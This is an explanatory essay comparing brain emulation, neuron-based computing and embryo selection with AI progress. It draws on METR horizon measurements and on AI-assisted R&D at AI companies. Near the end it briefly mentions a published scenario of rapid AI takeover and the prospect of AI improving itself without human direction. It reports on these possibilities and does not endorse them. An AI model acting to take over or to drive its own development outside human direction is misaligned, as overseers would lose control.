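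Cortical Labs is building larger installations. A rack of 20 units began running at the National University of Singapore's medical school in August 2026, and a site in Melbourne has 120, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026). At about 200,000 neurons per unit, the Singapore rack has about 4 million neurons, while a mouse's brain has about 70 million. Some outlets give 800,000 neurons per unit, according to RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»*. The company has also linked 15 units into a system called HIVE, in which separate cultures work on parts of one problem. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, reports that early experiments suggest HIVE could beat conventional AI at certain tasks. Because a few lines of code are enough to play Pong without missing, such a claim needs a published comparison with a good program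 for the same task.

### What the life support costs

The main commercial argument for these machines is that neurons use very little energy. A brain's 86 billion neurons run on 20 watts, so the 200,000 in a CL1 should need about 50 microwatts. FinalSpark has claimed that living processors could use a million times less power than digital ones.

The living neurons in a CL1 need pumps, warmth, filters and electronics. TechSpot reports that a rack of 30 CL1s draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per unit. The neurons account for less than two millionths of that power. Technicians in Singapore feed the cells sugar, nutrients and buffers every three days, and a mixer supplies carbon dioxide, oxygen and nitrogen. Growing new cells takes additional energy and labour.

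Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole brain implies about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s for the CL1's 200,000 neurons. An H100 chip delivers some 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for every 30 watts, about 18,000 times as much. At the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the chip's advantage would still be about 180-fold. To match the chip at his central estimate, a CL1 would have to keep nearly 4 billion neurons alive on the same 30 watts, and they would have to work as well in a dish as in a brain. Larger cultures could share one set of pumps, so computation per watt should improve with size. Nexithon Technologies points out that no published benchmark supports the energy claim.

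| | Neurons on a chip | Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 50 microwatts for the cells, 30 watts for a CL1 | 700 watts for an H100, with far more computing per watt |
| Serial speed | About 200 dependent steps per second | Millions or more, depending on the step |
| Learning from few examples | Slight improvement at Pong within 20 minutes | Programs that start from nothing often need many more games, while trained models can pick up some tasks from a few examples |
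| Lifespan | 100 days to six months | Years |
| Reproducibility | Every culture wires itself differently | The same program runs on any similar chip |
| Copying | No known way to copy what a culture has learned | Minutes, even for a large model |
| Input and output | 59 electrodes for 200,000 neurons in a CL1 | Terabytes per second between chip and memory |

The neurons' most promising advantage is learning from few examples. Khajehnejad and colleagues (2024), also working with Cortical Labs, compared DishBrain's cultures with three standard learning algorithms after the same small number of games, and the cultures did better. But the algorithms started with no knowledge and are well known for needing a lot of practice. They could also have played thousands of games in the time the cultures took, and kept the skill afterwards.

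Neuron speed matters little for a machine that deals with the physical world at an animal's pace. A robot catching a ball can work in steps of 5 milliseconds. Speed also doesn't matter to a pharmaceutical company that buys a CL1 to see how human neurons react to a drug, which may be the best use for the device. But a long chain of reasoning would still run at neuron speed, whatever electronics surrounded the cells, and linking 15 cultures doesn't change that.

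## Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation would avoid the speed limits of living neurons by replacing them with software. If it worked, a computer could run a copy of a particular person's mind, perhaps much faster than the original. As of late 2026, researchers have complete wiring maps of worms and flies, and models that reproduce a few of the animals' behaviours. Nobody has faithfully emulated any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons.

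### Emulation and simulation

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) gives the standard definitions of simulation and emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original system, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal process.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since the roadmap. It illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If somebody asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably invent one, while an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

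Researchers don't yet know how much detail an emulation needs. Experts at the workshop that led to the roadmap mostly expected it to need a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a human brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with the simpler model and 10²⁵ FLOP/s with the more detailed one. Both figures are well above Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

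Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goals of brain emulation, which are to record the activity of a living brain, map its structure, and run the result in a real or virtual body.

### Recording a living brain

Recordings show how each neuron responds to its inputs, and researchers can check a model against them. Calcium imaging covers the most neurons. Researchers give an animal a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, as it does during a spike, and film the glow through a microscope. The glow rises and fades slowly, so spikes in quick succession blur together. Electrodes record every spike but reach at most a few thousand neurons.

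No method has yet captured every spike from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once, the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues set for a "whole brain". The closest attempts are in zebrafish larvae, which are transparent. One group filmed more than 70,000 of a larva's roughly 100,000 neurons, but only about once per second. Another used a dye that responds to voltage instead of calcium and took over 200 images per second, fast enough to detect single spikes, but covered at most about a third of the brain, in a single fish.

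Large brains are much harder to record because tissue scatters light. In mice, microscopes can separate individual cells only down to about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recording covers about a million of the mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons, near the surface, at two images per second. People can't be given the glowing protein for research, so surgeons have instead used a single probe during operations to record up to about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain at this resolution may never be possible.

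### Mapping the wiring

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Researchers make one with the slicing and scanning procedure that Bostrom described, which destroys the brain. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals and photograph slices tens of nanometres thick with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron into two or merging two into one.

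The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years. John White and colleagues finished it in 1986, after tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed images from several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Most of the saving comes from using AI to trace the neurons. Correcting the software's errors still took 33 person-years for the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain.

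A mouse neuron costs more than $100 to correct because it is larger and has a more complicated shape. Correcting the local axon of one pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex, takes about 40 hours, or $400 at outsourced wages of $10 an hour. If every neuron in the mouse's neocortex were that difficult, correcting all 8.6 million would cost $3.4 billion. Published estimates for the whole brain start at about $1 billion. Better software could lower these costs quickly. A 2025 preprint on a system called PATHFINDER reported that it sped up corrections 84-fold on high-quality images. The same gain across the mouse neocortex would cut the $3.4 billion to about $40 million.

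For a human brain, even $100 per neuron would come to $8.6 trillion. The cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron to bring the total below $1 billion.

Electron microscopes also show little about the molecules at a synapse, which affect how strongly it acts. Expansion microscopy may help with both problems. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it enough for an ordinary light microscope to show synapses. They can also label particular proteins with dyes. The research organisation E11 Bio used a mixture of 18 proteins to give neurons different "barcodes". Software could then match pieces of the same neuron across gaps, which made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour. Nobody has yet tried this on a whole mammalian brain.

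### Running the model

Most large models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the membrane as the resistor and capacitor described earlier:

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*rest) + *RI*.

The voltage *V* drifts towards its resting value *V*rest while the input current *I* pushes it up. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. Simulating a millisecond of brain time this way takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations, compared with several hundred to over a thousand for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the opening and closing of ion channels.

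Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic to simulating a mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The whole mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of what one Nvidia H100 delivers, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Storing the model would take four to eight of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each.

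A Blackwell Ultra reads about 8 terabytes per second, so reading all its memory takes 36 milliseconds. A program that looked up every synapse once per millisecond of brain time would therefore run 36 times slower than real time. Good programs avoid this by looking up only the synapses that have just received a spike. But each spike may have thousands of targets on other chips, so the links between chips then limit the speed.

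The table gives figures for a mouse and a human. The human figures for running the model and correcting its wiring simply scale up the cost per neuron.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes to scan the brain | 40–50 large ones for five years | About 30,000 for ten years |
| Images at 10-nanometre resolution | 1 exabyte | 2,000–2,800 exabytes |
| Correcting the wiring map | $1 billion or more | $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron |
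| Arithmetic in real time | About 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Memory to run the model | 1–2 terabytes | 1,300–2,600 terabytes |

Compression could shrink the images of a human brain by a factor of up to 128, to about 20 exabytes. A human-scale model would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultra chips for its memory, and those chips could do over ten times the arithmetic the model requires. A large data centre already has that many chips, so scanning a human brain is a bigger obstacle than running the model.

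Researchers have already run a model with about as many neurons as a human brain. The Digital Twin Brain, by Lu and colleagues, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its neurons fired 7 to 30 times per second on average, far above the real rate, so a more realistic model would have fewer spikes to transmit, but it would also have at least twice as many synapses. The model isn't a copy of any person's brain, because its wiring came from brain scans that show how strongly regions connect but not which neurons connect.

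A brain model also needs a body, or at least a virtual one. Without one, nobody can test whether the model's outputs would make an animal behave sensibly, or whether the model would respond properly to the results of the animal's movements.

### From worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Best recording | Best wiring map | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About half the neurons, 1–2 times per second | Complete, in several worms | Crawl in zigzags towards a chemical |
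| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Over 70,000 neurons, once per second | Scanned, corrections unfinished | Hold position in moving water |
| Adult fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain 28 times per second, too coarse to separate every cell | Complete | Predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | A million neurons, twice per second | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Reproduce activity in part of the visual cortex |
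| Human | 86 billion | About 100 neurons from one probe | 1 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Run at full size with estimated wiring |

The worm is the best evidence that a connectome isn't enough to copy a brain into software. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, and any laptop could simulate its roughly 300 neurons. The volunteer project OpenWorm has worked on a digital worm since 2011, and its model can do basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, has 136 detailed neurons in a virtual body that senses its surroundings. It reproduces one kind of movement, and its builders had to adjust the synapses until the model's neural activity matched recordings.

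Wiring can also be a poor guide to how signals travel. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and observed how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Purely statistical models need recordings from many worms to predict neural activity far ahead. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 time steps ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

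### The fly model of 2024

Flies have given better results. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the adult fly's connectome into a model with more than 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons and over 50 million synapses. All the neurons had the same electrical properties. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* was

*w*ᵢⱼ = *W* × *s*ⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ,

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them and *s*ⱼ is +1 or −1, depending on whether neuron *j* excites or inhibits its targets. The constant *W* was the only number that Shiu's group fitted. They set it so that 100 spikes per second in the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum.

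According to the 2025 report, which Shiu co-authored, the model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming. In some tests, Shiu's group activated neurons in the model and checked whether the other neurons that responded matched recordings from real flies. In others, they checked whether silencing or activating a neuron in a fly had the effect the model predicted. The 91% therefore measures how well the model predicts results for particular circuits, not how much of a fly's behaviour it reproduces.

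Even so, the result is striking for a model with one fitted number. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) got further with vision by taking a network with the fly's own connections and training it to detect motion in films. Its neurons developed many of the response patterns seen in real flies. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, a simulated optic lobe from the same year accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different visual stimuli. Sebastian Seung, a leader of the fly connectome project, described such work as the start of "connectome-based brain simulation".

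### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside flickering dots that represented its brain. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon planned to emulate a mouse's brain within two years and eventually a human's.

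Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a detailed model of the fly's body that other researchers had built. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) describes how the system works:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few hand-picked neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into an instruction such as "walk forward" or "groom".
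4. Ready-made controllers in the body model carry out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses next.

The controllers could already produce walking and grooming. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon's model included none of these neurons. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon admitted most of this in a technical post, where it described the visual activity on screen as "somewhat decorative" and said that the demonstration did not prove that structure alone could recover all of a fly's behaviour.

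Two weeks later, a University of Washington group showed that such a video proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and Abe (2026) connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They kept the worm network fixed and trained a second network to translate its output into leg movements. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body the way Eon did it. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

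The sphinx means that lifelike movement is weak evidence for an emulation. A fair test would replace the connectome with a scrambled one and check whether the behaviour got worse. The sphinx doesn't weaken Shiu's 2024 results, since his group tested predictions about individual neurons that could not have come from a worm's brain.

### Flies that play video games

In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus announced the complete connectome of an adult male fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that within days programmers had used it to play Doom and Super Mario 64. Others connected it to Minecraft, a robot and the virtual-reality rhythm game Beat Saber.

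In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) enjoyed the demonstrations but explained why none of them is an upload. Most of those whose code he could find don't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly was trained so heavily on a single song that it couldn't play others, and it hardly used its visual input. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connection strengths until the system played the game well. The performance then comes mostly from the training, and the fly's wiring contributes little.

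The new map fills one of the gaps in Eon's fly because it includes the nerve cord. A model could in principle move a virtual fly's legs through the same neurons a real fly uses, without ready-made controllers. Mineault calls this a possible "game changer" for simulation, but getting the whole loop to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of the cells. Shiu's group handled this by treating every neuron as identical. Researchers can instead adjust the missing values until the model matches recordings, but many different settings can produce the same overall activity, so a match doesn't show that the model works as the brain does.

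Experiments that activate one neuron and measure its effect on the others can narrow the choices. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion pairs, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse. If neurons without a synapse barely affect each other, only about 2 million pairs need testing, though results from the worm give reason to doubt that assumption.

The released chemicals that make the worm hard to model are a problem in every animal. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and many small proteins called neuropeptides, change how whole groups of neurons respond, for seconds or hours. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Most large models omit neuromodulators, so they cannot reproduce, for example, a hungry fly's preference for cooler places if that preference depends on these chemicals.

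Some changes happen inside cells and take even longer. A zebrafish larva that is repeatedly exposed to a harmless stimulus learns to stop fleeing from it, and the lasting form of this learning requires its neurons to make new proteins. An emulation would have to include that process or replace it with a simpler rule that has the same effect. It would also need to include the growth and loss of synapses over years, while still computing spikes that last a millisecond.

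Learning rules matter most when the goal is to emulate a scientist. A scan captures the brain's connections at one moment, but not how experience would have changed them. An emulated researcher without working learning rules would be like a patient who can't form new memories, and could hardly carry out a months-long project. Success with flies may also make the problem look easier than it is. Mineault notes that wiring is similar from one fly to the next and drives much of the animal's behavior, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning.

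Since nobody can record every neuron in a human brain, researchers would have to infer these missing values from the brain's structure. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where both can be measured, and applying the rules to larger brains. Nobody knows whether rules from a fly would hold in a human cortex.

### How fast an emulation could run

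Software doesn't have to wait for ion channels to open and close, so simulating a millisecond of brain activity takes only as long as the calculation. If a computer finishes that calculation in 10 microseconds, the emulation runs 100 times as fast as the original brain and completes about 20,000 neural steps per second, each depending on the last, instead of 200.

Communication would probably be the first limit. The computer's chips have to tell each other which neurons have fired, but they don't have to do so continuously. If a spike takes at least a time *d* to affect another neuron, each chip can work through a stretch of brain time of length *d* before it needs news from the others. So

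speed-up ≤ *d* / *t*,

where *t* is the time an exchange takes. Suppose that *d* is half a millisecond. An exchange among thousands of chips in 5 microseconds, which would be fast for existing clusters, allows a speed-up of 100. If the machine is 100 metres across, light in optical fibre takes half a microsecond to cross it, so the limit is 1,000. The 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest would require a machine no more than 10 metres across. Some neurons also have direct electrical connections, called gap junctions, with almost no delay, and including them would force the chips to communicate more often.

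The time needed for arithmetic also limits how fast an emulation can run, even if every neuron has its own circuit. A simple model neuron needs up to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time. Done one after another at 3 nanoseconds each, these take 120 nanoseconds, which allows a speed-up of about 8,000. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with 1,000 operations in sequence would be limited to a speed-up of about 330, though a good circuit could do some of them at the same time. An emulation would therefore have a smaller speed advantage if it needed more biological detail.

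Running an emulation at 100 times normal speed takes 100 times as much arithmetic per second, or up to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human brain on the scaled estimate above. That is the peak output of some 30,000 H100s. The same hardware could instead run many copies at normal speed, which would suit work that is easy to divide among people.

### Spillover into brain-inspired AI

Bostrom had good reason to expect neuromorphic AI before a faithful copy of a person. A copy needs all of a brain's important mechanisms and the details of one individual, whereas an AI designer needs only a few mechanisms that work and can combine them with ordinary software. Someone who discovered how the cortex adjusts its synapses could try the rule in an artificial network right away, without scanning anyone's brain.

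Researchers have drawn on partial knowledge of the brain before. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a forerunner of the networks that later transformed image recognition. He based its layers on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of how cells in the visual cortex respond to lines and edges. Hubel and Wiesel had used electrodes to record from single cells, decades before anyone mapped even a cubic millimetre of cortex.

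Learning general rules from small animals makes spillover into AI design more likely. AI designers would have little to borrow if technicians could copy a brain without understanding it, which was one hope for emulation. If researchers instead have to work out how structure determines function and how synapses learn, they will know this before anyone finishes scanning a human brain. The rules by which synapses learn are also what AI designers would most like to take from the brain, since people learn many things from far fewer examples than machines need.

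The main reply is that AI has advanced without this help. The leading language models were developed without connectomes, and so far AI has helped brain mapping more than the reverse. A field of 500 people may add little to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The sphinx supports this reply in a small way, because it could walk with a worm's brain, which suggests that the fly's particular wiring mattered little.

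Some people see spillover as a benefit. Zanichelli and colleagues list AI with a brain-like architecture among the reasons people support emulation, since some hope such AI would be easier to align with human values. Bostrom's expectation about which would come first still looks sound, but it matters less in practice than it did in 2014. He worried that emulation research would speed up AI, which has since advanced far without that help.

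## Whether enhanced people could arrive before capable machines

A child born from an embryo selected in 2027 could start doing research in about 2051. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they have time to do so dozens of times before then. Embryo selection could produce enhanced researchers before capable machines arrive only if AI progress stopped or slowed drastically for about two decades. Enhancing adults would take less time, but no treatment that does this exists.

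### How long one round of improvement takes

| Route | One round | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | About 24 years from embryo to researcher | Childhood and education |
| Iterated embryo selection | Six months or less per round, if it worked, then the same 24 years | Childhood and education |
| Implants | Several years per device | Surgery, follow-up and approval |
| Editing adult brains | Years, once somebody starts a first trial | Delivery to neurons and safety testing |
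| AI models | Weeks to months | Training and testing |

Neuralink put its first implant into a patient in January 2024 and didn't get approval for a pivotal trial until November 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 alone, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

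Embryo scores can improve much faster than children grow up. Companies can test a new score on existing data from adult siblings, so they could release a better one every year or two. But a child benefits only from the score that existed at conception. And if the plan relies on enhanced people to improve the method, each round of improvement takes a generation.

### A child selected in 2027

| Step | Age | Year |
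|---|---|---|
| Parents choose an embryo | – | 2027 |
| Birth | 0 | 2028 |
| Starts university | 18 | 2046 |
| Starts research | 22–24 | 2050–2052 |
| Completes a doctorate | about 28 | 2056 |

A prodigy who skipped five years of school might start in 2046. The oldest children from embryos that Nucleus scored are about two years ahead of this timetable.

The methods that promise larger gains would start later. If iterated selection became safe enough to use in 2035, the first people it produced would enter research in about 2059. When Benson-Tilsen set his goal of +7 SD in 2024, he assumed some decades remained to solve the problems of building machine intelligence.

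### How many able people selection would add

Suppose that selection raises a child's expected IQ by 7 points, the gain Nucleus claims for ten embryos. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* SDs, the share of people above 145 is

1 − Φ(3) = 0.135% without selection,

1 − Φ(3 − 7/15) = 0.565% with it.

People above 145 would therefore be about 4.2 times as common among the selected children. IVF accounted for 2.8% of US births in 2024, according to Exame (2026), which relays figures from The Economist. If the parents of all those babies had selected for intelligence, the national share above 145 in that year's births would have changed by a factor of

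0.972 + 0.028 × 4.2 = 1.09.

The number of people with an IQ above 145 would rise by about 9%. With roughly 3.6 million births a year, that is about 430 more people per year of births, on top of 4,900, and only a few of them would choose to work on AI.

The calculation assumes that IQ follows the normal curve that far from the mean, that IVF children would otherwise average 100, and that every child gets the full 7 points. It also assumes that the spread of scores stays the same. Selection narrows the spread slightly because parents pick from one end of the range, and accounting for this lowers the factor from 4.2 to about 3.3 and the national rise to about 6%.

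The 7-point gain is the least realistic assumption. Exame notes that many couples get only two or three viable embryos per cycle. With three embryos, the formula gives a gain of 3.9 points, and the national share above 145 rises by less than 4% even if every transfer succeeds. The assumed starting mean, however, may make the estimate too low. If the children of IVF parents would have averaged 105 anyway, a 7-point gain would add about 1,000 people above 145 per year instead of 430.

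With a stronger method, the small number of IVF births would be much less of a limit. If repeated selection produced the 50-point gain that Benson-Tilsen calculated, 63% of the selected children would have IQs above 145, and the same 2.8% of births would raise the national share above that level about 14-fold. This is the best argument for working on strong methods instead of spreading weak ones, but it doesn't mean enhanced people would arrive any sooner.

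### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the recorded or estimated time skilled people need to do it. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon at 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months later. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

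These measurements are now close to their ceiling. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had estimated the human time for 26 of those instead of measuring it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide mostly shows that the tasks had become too easy.

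The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore doesn't guarantee that the next doubling will be as easy as the last.

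On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), having added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but there is no such quick check for the choice of a research direction.

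Mathematics shows how fast AI can improve where checking is easy. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of hard problems whose top level, Tier 4, is meant to be difficult even for specialists. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that had defeated every model, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

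In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. If it does, AI has helped solve a problem that generations of the most able people could not, which is the kind of work that supporters of enhancing humans first expect enhanced people to do.

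### AI that helps to build AI

AI could get even further ahead of human enhancement if it speeds up its own development. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models for the ratings.

An outside estimate followed in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. The estimate rests mainly on a capability index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on that index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, so without AI's help the models would have improved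 only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate depends on the choice of data. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it’s hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the details would help other developers go faster.

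Employees who used the best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a company moving 1.9 times as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, but Amdahl's law could explain much of the difference. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job gets done only 1.8 times as fast.

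OpenAI has published figures on what its agents, models that work through a task on their own, can do in its own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), these changed as follows:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. A team that lost 40% of its people and kept up its output would produce about 1.7 times as much per person, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

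None of this amounts to a self-sustaining loop, in which AI builds better AI without people directing the work. OpenAI says people remain central to its research, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Every AI-designed test in METR's November results failed, which suggests the same. Each further improvement is also harder to make than the last, and a doubled pace with people in charge doesn't show that a loop would overcome this.

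But it may not be far off. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year. Anthropic has a warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached that point, but METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July already had, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

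### How slow AI would have to be

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most detailed case that such figures exaggerate AI's progress, using data from inside AI companies instead of benchmarks. He estimates, after adjustments, that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks that would take 9 minutes. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

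Even so, Naam's starting point leaves AI a long way ahead of a child selected in 2027. Suppose that a capable machine is one that succeeds 80% of the time on a year of skilled work, or 2,000 hours. Getting there from 16 minutes takes

log₂(2,000 × 60 / 16) ≈ 12.9 doublings.

The arrival date then depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | A year of work by |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2031 |
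| 7 months, METR's average since 2019 | 2034 |
| 12 months | 2039 |
| 23 months | 2051 |

The selected child would start research first only if each doubling took nearly two years. The extrapolation is crude, since work that requires judgment may not follow the same curve, and a machine that finished year-long projects might still not be a superintelligence. But starting the extrapolation from real-world tasks instead of benchmarks adds only about five doublings, or 20 months at a 4-month pace, so enhanced people would arrive first only if the growth itself were slow.

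### Forecasts for AI and emulation

Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, which is best known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a rapid AI takeover. He believes the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz disagrees with the group in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people slow development down. Both forecasts followed METR's report. Mother Jones notes that many premises behind such warnings are contested, and that most people in the field who fear extreme risks expect them in a few years, not a few months.

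The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a median of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%, and half of it falls by their median date, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring an AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The institute ran the survey in April and May, and has said that benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

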